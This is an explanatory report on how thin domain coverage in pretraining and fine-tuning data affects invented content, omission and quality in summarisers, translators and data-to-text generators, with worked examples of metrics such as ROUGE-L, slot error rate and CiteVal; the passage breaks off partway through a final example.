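# How uneven domain coverage in training data affects the reliability of fine-tuned text generators

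## Background: how text generators are trained and what domain coverage means

A text generator takes an input, such as a meeting transcript, a sentence in French or a request for code, and writes text in response. Most current generators begin as large language models. Developers first train them on text from the web and then fine-tune them, which means training them further on examples of one task. Both sets of training text cover some domains more than others. A summariser for meetings may learn from thousands of city council sessions and a few dozen research meetings because those are the records that exist. Researchers want to know whether summaries, translations and code get worse on kinds of input that were rare in training, and whether the model makes more things up on those inputs. The evidence that quality drops is firmer than the evidence that the model makes more things up.

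### Generating text one token at a time

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Write x for the input and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the output. The model defines the probability of a whole output as a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the input and everything already written. A model that produces text this way is a sequence generator. At every step it computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the exponential gives every token a probability above zero, even tokens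 that make no sense in context. One token in the vocabulary marks the end of the sequence, so the model predicts when to stop the same way it predicts any other token.

Training follows the principle of maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the training texts as probable as possible. For one pair of input and output the loss is

loss(x, y) = −∑ₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

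A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. An optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over all examples. During training the earlier tokens always come from the reference text, but in use the model generates them itself, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it.

The training loss rises steeply when the model gives almost no probability to a text in the training set, but it has no separate penalty for giving some probability to plausible texts outside it. It also has no term for whether a statement is true. Aboulalaâ attributes much of what people call hallucination to this combination.

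A decoding method is the rule for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a sequence of probability 0.18, although the best sequence starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping the best few partial sequences at each step. It suits translation and summarisation, where the input largely determines the output.

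Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, an illustrative figure from Aboulalaâ, a 500-token text is almost certain to contain at least one. Deployed chat systems therefore sharpen the distribution (a low "temperature") or cut off its tail, for instance by keeping only the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that cutting off the tail often discards the correct token for a rare fact.

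*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that greedy decoding remains in wide use. It is convenient for studying domains because it removes chance from the output. If a greedily decoded summary contains an invented date, that date was the model's highest-probability option at that step, not the result of random sampling.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and adapters

In pretraining, developers cut a huge corpus into blocks of a few thousand tokens and train the model to predict every token from the ones before it. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting base model on a much smaller set of input-output pairs, such as an article and its summary, or a question in English and the database query that answers it. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the fine-tuning objective as the same sum of log-probabilities used in pretraining, but over the output tokens given the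 input.

There are two main ways to fine-tune a model. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while adapter training freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights. In LoRA (Hu et al.), the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W₀, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins. *QLoRA* (Dettmers et al., 2023) cuts memory use further by storing each frozen weight in four bits, which makes it possible to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card.

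The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA affects reliability only slightly when measured by average loss. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 72 matched comparisons in which full fine-tuning always did at least as well as LoRA on held-out text, but LoRA recovered a median of 98% of the improvement. Average loss could still hide a larger gap on a rare domain.

A model fine-tuned with LoRA can forget even though its base weights are frozen, because the correction BA changes what every adapted layer computes. Biderman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and forgets less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces that result when each method runs only at its best learning rate for the new task. When lower learning rates were also considered, full fine-tuning could learn more and forget less than LoRA, at least on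 GPT-2, a small older model. Using an adapter therefore does not guarantee that what the base model learned about a domain will survive fine-tuning on other domains.

### Domains and the two kinds of coverage

In this report, a domain is a set of inputs that share subject matter, vocabulary or format, such as parliamentary debates or airport records. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) observes that researchers tend to use the word for almost any property of a text, other than its language type, that makes a model transfer badly. Taken literally, that usage makes the field's central claim circular, because models would do worse on unfamiliar domains by definition. A definition therefore has to be based on the inputs rather than on how well models handle them.

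Topic and format need separate attention. A survey of domain adaptation in translation, *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), distinguishes a text's topic from its genre and its provenance, or source. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 topics and, independently, 24 formats. The two labels were nearly unrelated, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10, where 0 means independence. A corpus can therefore contain plenty of text on a topic but little in the format a user needs. Provenance was too fine-grained for sorting this corpus, which drew on about 18,500 websites with more than a thousand pages each and another 14.7 million with fewer.

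A domain's coverage is the amount of training material it has in each of the two stages of training. Pretraining coverage is the amount in the base model's corpus, and fine-tuning coverage is the amount in the set of input and output pairs.

Domain coverage in fine-tuning data is easy to count, but the count depends on the unit. Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, fine-tuned a summariser on five collections of meetings. The largest, city council proceedings, had 20.4 million training tokens, and the smallest, academic research meetings, had 0.58 million, about 1.4% of the total. Yet when they took 43 meetings from each collection, the research meetings came to 578,000 tokens and the council meetings to 137,000 in one of the draws. Token counts also overstate the coverage of domains with long inputs, since Sood and colleagues, like many others, computed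 the loss on the summary tokens alone. The research meetings averaged over 13,000 tokens each, while all their test summaries fitted within 2,048.

Pretraining coverage is much harder to establish than fine-tuning coverage, so claims about it are generally less well supported. Developers often keep their pretraining corpora private, and the open ones are too large to inspect by eye. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 619 generalisation experiments, found that most examined a gap between training and test data, and far fewer examined gaps involving the pretraining corpus. It also found that in a growing share of studies, researchers merely assumed that the test data differed from the model's earlier training data.

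The two kinds can vary separately. Imagine a summariser whose base model learned from a general web corpus and whose fine-tuning set holds thousands of European Parliament debates and thousands of ordinances from one rural county. Four inputs would meet four different situations:

- A new parliamentary debate has good coverage of both kinds. Politics is all over the web, and the fine-tuning pairs show what minutes of a debate contain.
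- A cooking recipe has good pretraining coverage and no fine-tuning coverage. The base model can continue a recipe fluently, but no pair shows what a summary of one should keep.
- A county ordinance has good fine-tuning coverage and thin pretraining coverage. Badhe and colleagues list local statutes among the subjects that general corpora barely contain. The form of the summary is familiar, but the local terms and facts come almost entirely from the fine-tuning pairs.
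- A case note about a rare disease has neither. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases in patient records, even with the relevant symptoms in the prompt.

The recipe and the ordinance are the useful cases for research because they separate the two kinds. The recipe summary would probably include the wrong content and format it badly, while the ordinance summary would probably misstate details.

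Domains with little training data differ from domains with none. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets for testing models on data that differs from their training data, describes the training data as a mixture in which each domain d has a weight q_d. An unseen domain has weight zero, so any success on it depends on what the model learned from other data. An underrepresented domain has a small positive weight, so it contributes to the loss, and developers can raise its weight by repeating its examples. In one of the ten datasets, a model classified land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although both regions were in its training set. This result is weak evidence of how common such gaps are, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets in which the change of domain did no appreciable harm.

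The distinction between the two is less clear when a domain appears very rarely in training. It also depends on the training stage. The recipe is unseen in fine-tuning but not in pretraining, so "unseen" is ambiguous unless the stage is specified.

### Invented content, irrelevant content and omission

Output can go wrong in several ways, and thin coverage may not affect them all equally. Suppose a summariser receives this input: "The committee approved 40,000 euros to repair the Mill Lane bridge. Work starts in May. Councillor Ortiz voted against." Here are three faulty summaries.

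- "The committee approved 40,000 euros for the Mill Lane bridge, with Councillor Ortiz against. Work runs from May to August." The month of August is invented content: neither the input nor the facts support it.
- "Bridges need regular inspection to stay safe." This is irrelevant content. It is true and fluent, and it does not answer to the input.
- "The committee approved repairs to the Mill Lane bridge." This is omission. Every word is correct, but the sum, the date and the dissenting vote are missing.

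One output can contain more than one error. The sentence about inspections also omits everything the committee decided.

Researchers use "hallucination" for several overlapping things. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) separates faithfulness, which is consistency with the input, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. If a summary correctly adds that the bridge dates from 1911, but the input gives no date, the addition is factual but unfaithful, and a faithfulness score will count it as an error. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) instead separates "intrinsic" from "extrinsic" hallucination. Intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the input, as when a summary gives the sum as 400,000 euros when the input gave a different figure. Extrinsic hallucination conflicts with the training data, and the input can neither support nor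 refute it. Studies that report a single hallucination rate may be counting any of these, and few such rates include omissions.

### Why missing knowledge does not produce silence

A database returns an empty result when no record matches a query, but a sequence generator has no equivalent. For any input, softmax assigns probabilities that sum to one across the vocabulary, and the decoder picks a token from that distribution. If the training data barely covers the input's domain, the distribution may be flatter or may reflect patterns from better-covered domains, but the decoder still picks a token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes that "models are always supposed to give a guess for the next word."

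A model can write "I don't know" or end its output early, but it will do so only if training has made those tokens probable in that context. A fine-tuning set that pairs transcripts with finished minutes typically contains no examples of a writer declining to write something.

Word-by-word generation does not explain all the false statements that language models make. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that people also produce one word at a time, and their analysis covers any model fitted to a distribution of text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would fit its training corpus very poorly. Kalai and colleagues add that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score.

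Later training can teach a model to decline when it lacks information, but not in every case. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found internal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that by default lead it to respond that it lacks information. Other features, active for familiar names, suppress this default. They can do so even when the model has learned nothing about a person beyond the name, and the model then writes a plausible falsehood. If this holds more widely, a half-familiar subject may be riskier than a wholly unknown one, though the evidence comes from short prompts to one model.

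Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on questions that had no answer, or whose answer was missing from the supplied text. They compared the score of the best token for starting an answer with the score of the best token for declining. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%). The difference between the two scores also separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, so the models carried some signal that an answer was unavailable. The parts of the network that favoured answering acted in earlier layers than those that favoured declining, which were often too weak to reverse the result.

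## Measuring coverage and errors across domains

To test whether low coverage makes output worse, researchers need to measure how much training material each domain had and how often the model's output in that domain contains errors. They can measure each in several ways, and the choice of method can change the conclusion.

### Measures of coverage

The simplest measures of a domain's coverage in fine-tuning data are its share of the training tokens and its number of examples. These can give different results, as they do for the meeting collections that Sood and colleagues used. The number of examples is also hard to compare across those collections, because one example is a single agenda item in the council collection and a whole meeting in the academic one.

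Neither count reflects repetition. Sood and colleagues had to use each academic meeting about 11 times for the domain to make up a fifth of a 32-million-token training set. This raised the domain's token count to 6.4 million, but the set still contained only 43 different academic meetings.

Token counts also don't measure quality. Sood and colleagues had a language model delete lines of pure filler, such as greetings and false starts. The conversational collections lost about 15% of their tokens, and the resulting summaries were no worse by any measure they used. The researchers also cut long transcripts to fit a window of 16,384 tokens, but the reference summaries still covered the whole meeting. In the collection of European Parliament debates, the truncated transcripts kept only 65% of their content. Those pairs still counted toward the domain's coverage, even though they trained the model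 to report outcomes that its input did not contain.

For structured inputs, researchers can measure coverage one input at a time. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples such as (Bowditch crater, named after, Nathaniel Bowditch), in which a property links two entities. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph-to-text Generation Models for English and Russian* (Nikiforovskaya and Gardent, 2024) computes each test graph's unseen ratio, the share of its entities and properties that never occurred in the fine-tuning data. If that data included "named after" but neither entity, this triple would have an unseen ratio of two thirds. The ratio treats an entity that occurred once the same as one that occurred a thousand times, and it doesn't measure pretraining coverage.

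Measuring pretraining coverage requires searching the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) did this by counting entities, using software that finds names in the text and links them to a catalogue. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, object that this approach inherits the software's linking errors. The approach also measures coverage only for named entities, so it does not suit a question that asks who said a famous line.

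Zhang and colleagues instead counted n-grams, which are strings of n consecutive tokens. They built a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in a text, for 1.3 trillion tokens of the open RedPajama corpus to look up how often any string occurs. Exact matching misses paraphrases, and long strings are often absent. For example, 44% of the 5-grams in NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, did not occur in the corpus.

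Average counts of short n-grams have the opposite problem, because common strings dominate them. One example question asks who wrote the Communist Manifesto, published on 21 February 1848. Zhang and colleagues list counts for five strings from this question, including "Manifesto" (about 1.6 million) and "21, 1848" (about 4,600). "Manifesto" makes up 94% of the total for the five, so their average barely reflects how often the corpus mentions the date.

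### Why overlap scores cannot isolate invention

The most common automatic scores compare the output with a human-written reference text. BLEU measures how many of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference, with a penalty for short outputs. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym can raise the score.

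Suppose the reference is "The committee approved 40,000 euros for the bridge." An output that changes only the sum, to 400,000 euros, shares seven of eight words in order and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.88. The correct paraphrase "Councillors agreed to spend 40,000 euros repairing the bridge" shares only four words in order and gets 0.47. A low score can come from invention, omission or different wording, and an output with a serious error can still score high.

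Word overlap with reference texts tends to be a poor predictor of human ratings. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) covers 21 systems that wrote restaurant descriptions from structured data, and reports correlations below 0.2 between the two. For one-sentence summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that ROUGE and BERTScore correlated very weakly with human judgements of faithfulness. Textual entailment, in which a classifier estimates whether the source implies the summary, correlated more strongly. *FFCI* (2020) lists correlations of 0.20 for single-word ROUGE, 0.13 for BERTScore and 0.43 for entailment.

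Some researchers label any answer with a ROUGE-L score below 0.3 as hallucinated. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) checked this rule against three human annotators on 200 answers. Only 40% of the answers flagged by the rule were wrong, compared with 74% of those flagged by a language model acting as judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the difference would probably be smaller on ordinary data. The rule also penalises long answers. In one model's outputs, every answer of more than 100 tokens scored below the threshold, whether or not it was correct.

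Metrics built to detect hallucination are not a safe replacement. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compared several of them with human labels on six datasets, and only GPT-4 as a judge agreed consistently. The other metrics did well on some datasets and poorly on others. For comparing domains, this is arguably worse than uniformly poor performance, because an apparent gap between two domains may only reflect how well the metric works in each.

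### Slot error rate

When the input is a list of attributes, researchers can count errors directly. Each attribute is called a slot. The restaurant comparison used this formula for the slot error rate:

SER = (missed + added + wrong values + repeated) / slots

One input had three slots: the name Cotto, the type "coffee shop", and a location near The Bakers. One system added a low price range that wasn't in the input. Another omitted the type, calling Cotto "a place". A third gave the wrong type, calling it a pub. All three outputs have a slot error rate of 1/3, so only separate counts of additions, omissions and wrong values show whether a system invents or omits. Across the 21 systems, omission was the most common error, and systems that added less tended to omit more.

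Published error rates are often not comparable because papers use different formulas. *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015) counted only missing and redundant slots and could not handle yes/no attributes. Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, counted missed, incorrect and repeated slots. *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* (2019) used all four kinds of error and notes that the rate can exceed 1, since a text can contain more errors than its input has slots. The measure also assumes that the text should mention everything in the input. *Natural Language Generation at Scale* (2019) gives the example of a correct answer, "1792", that would be counted as missing three slots.

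Software usually finds the slots by matching patterns that someone wrote for the domain. Juraska and Walker spent dozens of hours on theirs, and human checkers confirmed at least 94% of the errors their software reported on three datasets. Simpler patterns can give misleading results. In the restaurant comparison, a script found no errors in 93% of one system's outputs, while crowd workers found none in 72%, though nobody checked the workers' answers. A new domain may need new patterns, and little-studied domains are the least likely to have good ones.

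### Human questions and fact-by-fact judging

Annotators can also assess omission and addition separately. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent asked annotators whether the text fully expressed every element of the graph, and whether the graph contained everything in the text. Only about 10% of applicants passed the qualifying test, which required 10 correct answers out of 15. The researchers used these questions, along with others on repetition and fluency, to screen pairs of graphs and texts from an automatically built dataset, and kept 2,126 of 4,167 pairs in one test set and 1,312 of 3,800 in the other. Without screening, references with missing or extra facts would have lowered the scores of correct outputs.

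Longer texts need a finer measure than a yes or no. Sood and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, split summaries into single facts and check each one. They calculated three scores:

- Completeness is the share of facts in the reference summary that the generated summary captures.
- Faithfulness is the share of facts in the generated summary that the transcript supports.
- Conciseness is the share of facts in the generated summary that the reference also contains.

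Suppose the reference in the earlier Mill Lane bridge example contains four facts: the approval, the sum, the start in May and the vote against. The summary that correctly reports all four but invents an end date in August has a completeness of 1 and a faithfulness of 4/5. The summary that mentions only the approval has a completeness of 1/4 and a faithfulness of 1. A model can therefore get a high faithfulness score by writing very little. The irrelevant sentence about bridge inspections scores zero on all three measures, so a low faithfulness score could mean that content is either irrelevant or invented.

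Two annotators checked 741 of the judge's decisions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It was about 0.8 between the two annotators. Between the judge and the annotators, it was 0.71 to 0.76 on completeness but only 0.57 to 0.62 on faithfulness. The judge's errors were mostly lenient. In 32 of the 34 faithfulness items where the annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had accepted an unsupported fact.

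Sood and colleagues argue that comparisons between their systems still hold because the same judge scored all of them. This is reasonable if the judge's error rate is about the same for each system. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction a of unsupported facts. A true faithfulness of f then appears as f + a(1 − f). If a is 0.25 for every system, true values of 0.80 and 0.60 appear as 0.85 and 0.70, so the order stays the same but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15.

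Comparisons between domains are riskier. If a is 0.5 in one domain and 0.1 in another, a true score of 0.70 in the first appears as 0.85, while a true score of 0.80 in the second appears as 0.82. The human check does little to rule this out because it measured agreement across all domains together. In the six academic test meetings, the judge had marked only 12 facts as unsupported, so there were very few of these to check.

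### Checking whether citations exist

Citations are easier to verify than most facts, since a database lookup can show whether a publication exists. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, introduced a score called CiteVal for references that a model writes from memory. If a response contains n citations and v of them are real, then

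P = v / n

R = min(v / M, 1)

CiteVal = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, and R measures whether the response contains enough real citations relative to M. M is the median number of citations across all models and prompts, which was 5 in the study. A model's final score is its average over prompts. A response with three real citations out of four has P = 0.75 and R = 0.6, for a score of 0.67. A response with five real citations out of ten has P = 0.5 and R = 1, and also scores 0.67, despite five invented references. A response whose only citation is real scores 0.33. CiteVal penalises responses for having few citations as well as for inventing them, so precision should be reported next to it.

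The software looks for each citation in CrossRef, a database of publications, and accepts it if the title is at least 90% similar to one in the database. In a manual check of 115 citations, it accepted 8 invented ones and rejected 3 real ones. It tests only whether the cited work exists, not whether it is relevant. Of the 35 real citations in that sample, 10 had nothing to do with the topic. All 10 were in the arts and humanities, where CiteVal scores were higher than in other fields.

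### Averaging over domains

Researchers often combine domain scores into one number, and the method of averaging can decide which system wins. A micro average weights every test item equally, while a macro average weights every domain equally. Suppose the test set has 900 items from one domain and 100 from another, and two systems get these shares right:

| | Large domain (900 items) | Small domain (100 items) | Micro average | Macro average |
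|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |
| System B | 85% | 70% | 83.5% | 77.5% |

System A gets 850 of the 1,000 items right and System B gets 835, so A has the higher micro average, but B's macro average is 12.5 points higher. The micro average predicts how often a system will be right if users send the same mix of inputs as the test set, but it can hide a system that fails most of the time in a small domain. Sood and colleagues found the same disagreement between the two averages when they compared different training mixtures.

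Macro averages are noisier than micro averages. In the example, the standard error is about 1 point for A's micro average and 2.5 points for its macro average, and nearly all of the macro average's error comes from the 100 items in the small domain. Real test sets can be far more lopsided. Sood and colleagues had 862 test items from council meetings and 6 from academic ones, so each academic meeting counted about as much as 144 council items in their macro average. For one of their models, the 95% interval for ROUGE was 0.21 to 0.35 on the academic meetings and 0.68 to 0.71 on the council items. Per-domain scores with intervals are more informative than either average.

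### Confounds, and designs that control them

Even when each domain's score is precise, coverage may not be the cause of the differences between them. Some domains have harder or longer inputs. References also differ in style, including length, which averaged 101 tokens for council items and 628 for academic meetings. When Sood and colleagues tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning, it wrote an average of 575 tokens for a council item and added headings and attendee lists that the references lacked. It came last of six models on macro-averaged BERTScore, largely because of this formatting. Fine-tuning on a domain teaches the model that domain's style, so overlap scores can rise without a gain in accuracy.

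The standard of evidence also varies. Abu Ahmad and colleagues asked two annotators in each field whether scientific claims were factual. Kappa was 0.57 in the life sciences but 0.06 in the arts and humanities, where raw agreement was still 73%. The researchers warn against reading much into differences between fields in the share of verified claims, because the available sources and what counts as a scientific fact differ so much.

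One remedy is to compare two models on the same domain rather than one model on two domains. Sood and colleagues fixed the total number of training tokens and changed only how they divided it among domains. At 32 million tokens, the academic meetings received 6.4 million under equal shares and 436,000 under proportional shares. They tested both models on the same meetings, so difficulty and reference style did not differ. However, only the equal-share model saw each academic meeting 11 times per pass through the data, so the models differed in repetition as well as coverage.

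Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on scientific text with their general base models, giving both the same 2,500 prompts. This controls for prompt difficulty, but it does not separate the effect of the scientific data from that of the training method, which varied between developers. One of the fine-tuned models was also designed to retrieve documents, unlike its base model. The researchers did not measure how well any pretraining corpus covered the topics.

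A third option is to group test inputs by their share of unfamiliar material, which can show whether quality falls steadily as that share increases. Nikiforovskaya and Gardent sorted graphs into bands by unseen ratio, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. Scores mostly fell as the ratio increased but rose again in the top band, probably because the graphs there were small, with 48% containing only one triple. Comparing graphs of the same size would be a better test.

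### Does coverage predict errors beyond the model's own probabilities?

If thin pretraining coverage leads to errors, counts from the corpus might help flag wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with RedPajama-INCITE, a family of models trained on the corpus the researchers had indexed. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which require answers from memory, and from CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. The main results counted any answer that did not exactly match a reference answer as a hallucination, so correct answers in different words were also counted as hallucinations.

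They measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5. For the two sets without a passage, n-gram counts for the question reached only about 0.6. The model's average log-probability for its own answer was a better predictor on all three sets. For CoQA, counts for the question had no measurable predictive value. The frequency of the answer itself was a strong signal there, but it weakened noticeably under the ROUGE-L labelling rule described above.

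Next, they trained small classifiers to separate right from wrong answers in samples with equal numbers of each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The results for the model with 7 billion weights were:

| Question set | Answer probability, one threshold | Answer probability, decision tree | Decision tree with coverage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
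| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are under two points, and the one on TriviaQA is well within the variation between runs. The gain on NQ-Open is large but less convincing, for three reasons. The simple threshold's results had a standard deviation of 12.6 points across five runs. The classifier with coverage also received the probability of the question, so the gain cannot be credited to corpus counts alone. And when Zhang and colleagues replaced raw counts with scores from a traditional n-gram language model, the same kind of tree reached only 55.2%. In that version, the counts helped partly by catching answers that contained only "Q:", which is a formatting failure rather than a gap in knowledge.

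So corpus counts add little information beyond the model's own probabilities, at least for these fairly old 3- and 7-billion-weight models. Coverage could still strongly affect accuracy. Training on a string tends to raise the probability that a model gives it, so the answer's probability may already reflect much of what the counts measure. A question's wording is also a poor guide to how well the corpus covers the fact that answers it. For example, one NQ-Open question asks how many episodes there are in season 6 of *Nashville*, and phrases like "how many episodes are there" can be common in a corpus that never gives the number.

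## Generating text from structured data in unseen domains

Some generators turn structured data, such as database records, into sentences. Invented content is easier to identify in this task than in summarisation, because the input lists every fact that the text may state. For example, given the triples (Alan Bean, birth place, Wheeler) and (Alan Bean, birth date, 15 March 1932), a correct output is "Alan Bean was born in Wheeler on 15 March 1932." Mentioning his walk on the Moon would be unfaithful, because it is not in the input. Leaving out the date would be an omission, because the model is not meant to choose which facts to include.

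The human-written texts must follow the same rule, but in some datasets they don't. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, report that texts in the EventNarrative dataset mention an average of 0.69 entities that are missing from their graphs. They count WebNLG, a widely used dataset, among the clean ones, but translators working for Nikiforovskaya and Gardent flagged problems in 165 of its English test items, including swapped subjects and objects.

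### WebNLG and its splits

WebNLG pairs small graphs with texts written by crowd workers. The graphs come from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and contain one to seven triples about an entity from some category. The 2020 English release has 16 training categories: airports, astronauts, buildings, cities, comics characters, food, monuments, sports teams, universities, written works, athletes, artists, celestial bodies, means of transport, politicians and companies. Its 1,779 test graphs fall into three groups:

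- Seen (490 graphs): every entity and property occurs in the training data.
- Unseen entities (393 graphs): the graphs include entities that the training data lacks.
- Unseen categories (896 graphs): the main entity belongs to none of the 16 categories.

The training set has 35,426 pairs of graphs and texts but little variety. In *Denoising Pre-Training and Data Augmentation Strategies for Enhanced RDF Verbalization with Transformers*, Montella, Fabre and colleagues (2020) counted only 747 different subjects and 385 different properties in it.

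Scores on "unseen" data from different years are not comparable. The original 2017 release had ten training categories, and in 2020 the organisers moved that release's unseen categories into the training set. In both releases, "unseen" means only that a category is absent from the fine-tuning data. If a base model was trained on Wikipedia, that text may have mentioned many of the test entities.

### How pretraining narrowed the gap

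Montella and colleagues tested what pretraining adds by training the same kind of network with and without it. For the pretrained version, they extracted rough triples from Wikipedia sentences and trained the network to reproduce each sentence from its triples. They then fine-tuned it on WebNLG. These are the BLEU scores:

| Training | Seen | Unseen entities | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
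| WebNLG only | 55.2 | 12.9 | 11.2 |
| Wikipedia triples, then WebNLG | 59.3 | 35.8 | 23.3 |

Without pretraining, the network was nearly useless outside its training domains. Pretraining added 4 points on seen graphs, 23 on unseen entities and 12 on unseen categories. The fine-tuning data covered the same domains with and without pretraining, so pretraining made up for part of what that data lacked. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from exposure to more names and subjects, and how much from additional training in turning triples into sentences.

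Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, found a similar pattern on the 2017 release. They fine-tuned T5, a family of models pretrained on web text and several language tasks, and compared it with systems designed for this task. One of these systems, DualEnc, scored 63.4 BLEU on seen graphs and 36.7 on unseen ones. T5-Large scored 63.9 on seen graphs, only slightly above DualEnc, and 52.8 on unseen ones, about 14 points above the best earlier system on those graphs.

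Model size also affected performance on unseen graphs. T5-Small, with 60 million weights, scored 38.8, no better than the older systems, while T5-Base, with 220 million, scored 49.4. Their scores on seen graphs differed by only 2 points, so a test of familiar categories alone would have hidden most of the difference.

Kale and Rastogi also asked people whether 250 outputs from each half of the test set conveyed the same information as the references. DualEnc's accuracy fell from 89% on seen graphs to 66% on unseen ones. For example, it wrote "Andra singer is rhythm and blues" where the input gave a singer's genre. T5-Large's accuracy fell only from 92% to 90%, which is well within sampling error. Its remaining BLEU gap of 11 points therefore probably reflects differences in wording more than factual errors.

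### New services in a dialogue system

Pretraining does not always reduce invented content in unseen domains. In *Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*, Du, Oraby and colleagues (2020) trained models to write an assistant's side of a conversation, such as asking which cuisine a customer wants. The models wrote placeholders like "$cuisine1" for software to fill in later. The input listed the slots to express, and one version also included a schema, a set of short descriptions of the service and its slots.

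The test services fell into three groups: services from the training data, new services in a familiar domain (such as a second restaurant service), and a new service in a new domain. Du and colleagues compared GPT-2, a pretrained language model, with two networks that had no such pretraining as generators. With the schema, the average slot error rates were:

| Model | Seen | New service, familiar domain | New domain |
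|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence network | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

GPT-2 was the most accurate model on familiar services and the least accurate in the new domain, where it added slots that were not in the input. The other two networks omitted slots but never added any.

The new domain consisted of one alarm service with ten test inputs, so 0.58 is a very rough estimate. Du and colleagues also used different decoding methods, sampling GPT-2's tokens at random from the most probable ones but using a search that blocked repeated slots for the other two models. Sampling may have contributed to the invented content, but it cannot fully explain it, because GPT-2 did very well on familiar services with the same method.

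GPT-2's error rate also varied widely among new services in familiar domains. It was 0.05 for a restaurant service and 0.74 for a flight service. The flight schema described the departure airport's name as "Number of the airport flying out from", so part of the higher error rate may come from a bad description rather than thin coverage.

### Familiar values in place of unfamiliar ones

A model that uses placeholders doesn't have to write unfamiliar names. In *Machine Translation Pre-training for Data-to-Text Generation*, Kale and Roy (2020) tested two models without placeholders. They fine-tuned both on about 3,500 examples of restaurant information in Czech, where names change their endings according to their role in the sentence. Both models had 93 million weights and were pre-trained on the same 57 million English-Czech sentence pairs. One was trained to translate between the languages,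 and the other, called MASS, was trained to fill in missing parts of sentences without using the translations.

Most values in the standard test set also occur in the training data, so Kale and Roy wrote 100 new inputs with 200 slots and 155 different values, all absent from the training data. The translation model expressed 91.5% of the slots correctly. MASS expressed none correctly and tended to write values from its training data or invent others.

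The following example shows how this can happen. The input (name: Taj Palace, food: Japanese) is one of theirs, but the probabilities and the faulty output are made up.

1. The model writes "The restaurant". Many training sentences begin this way, so the opening is easy.
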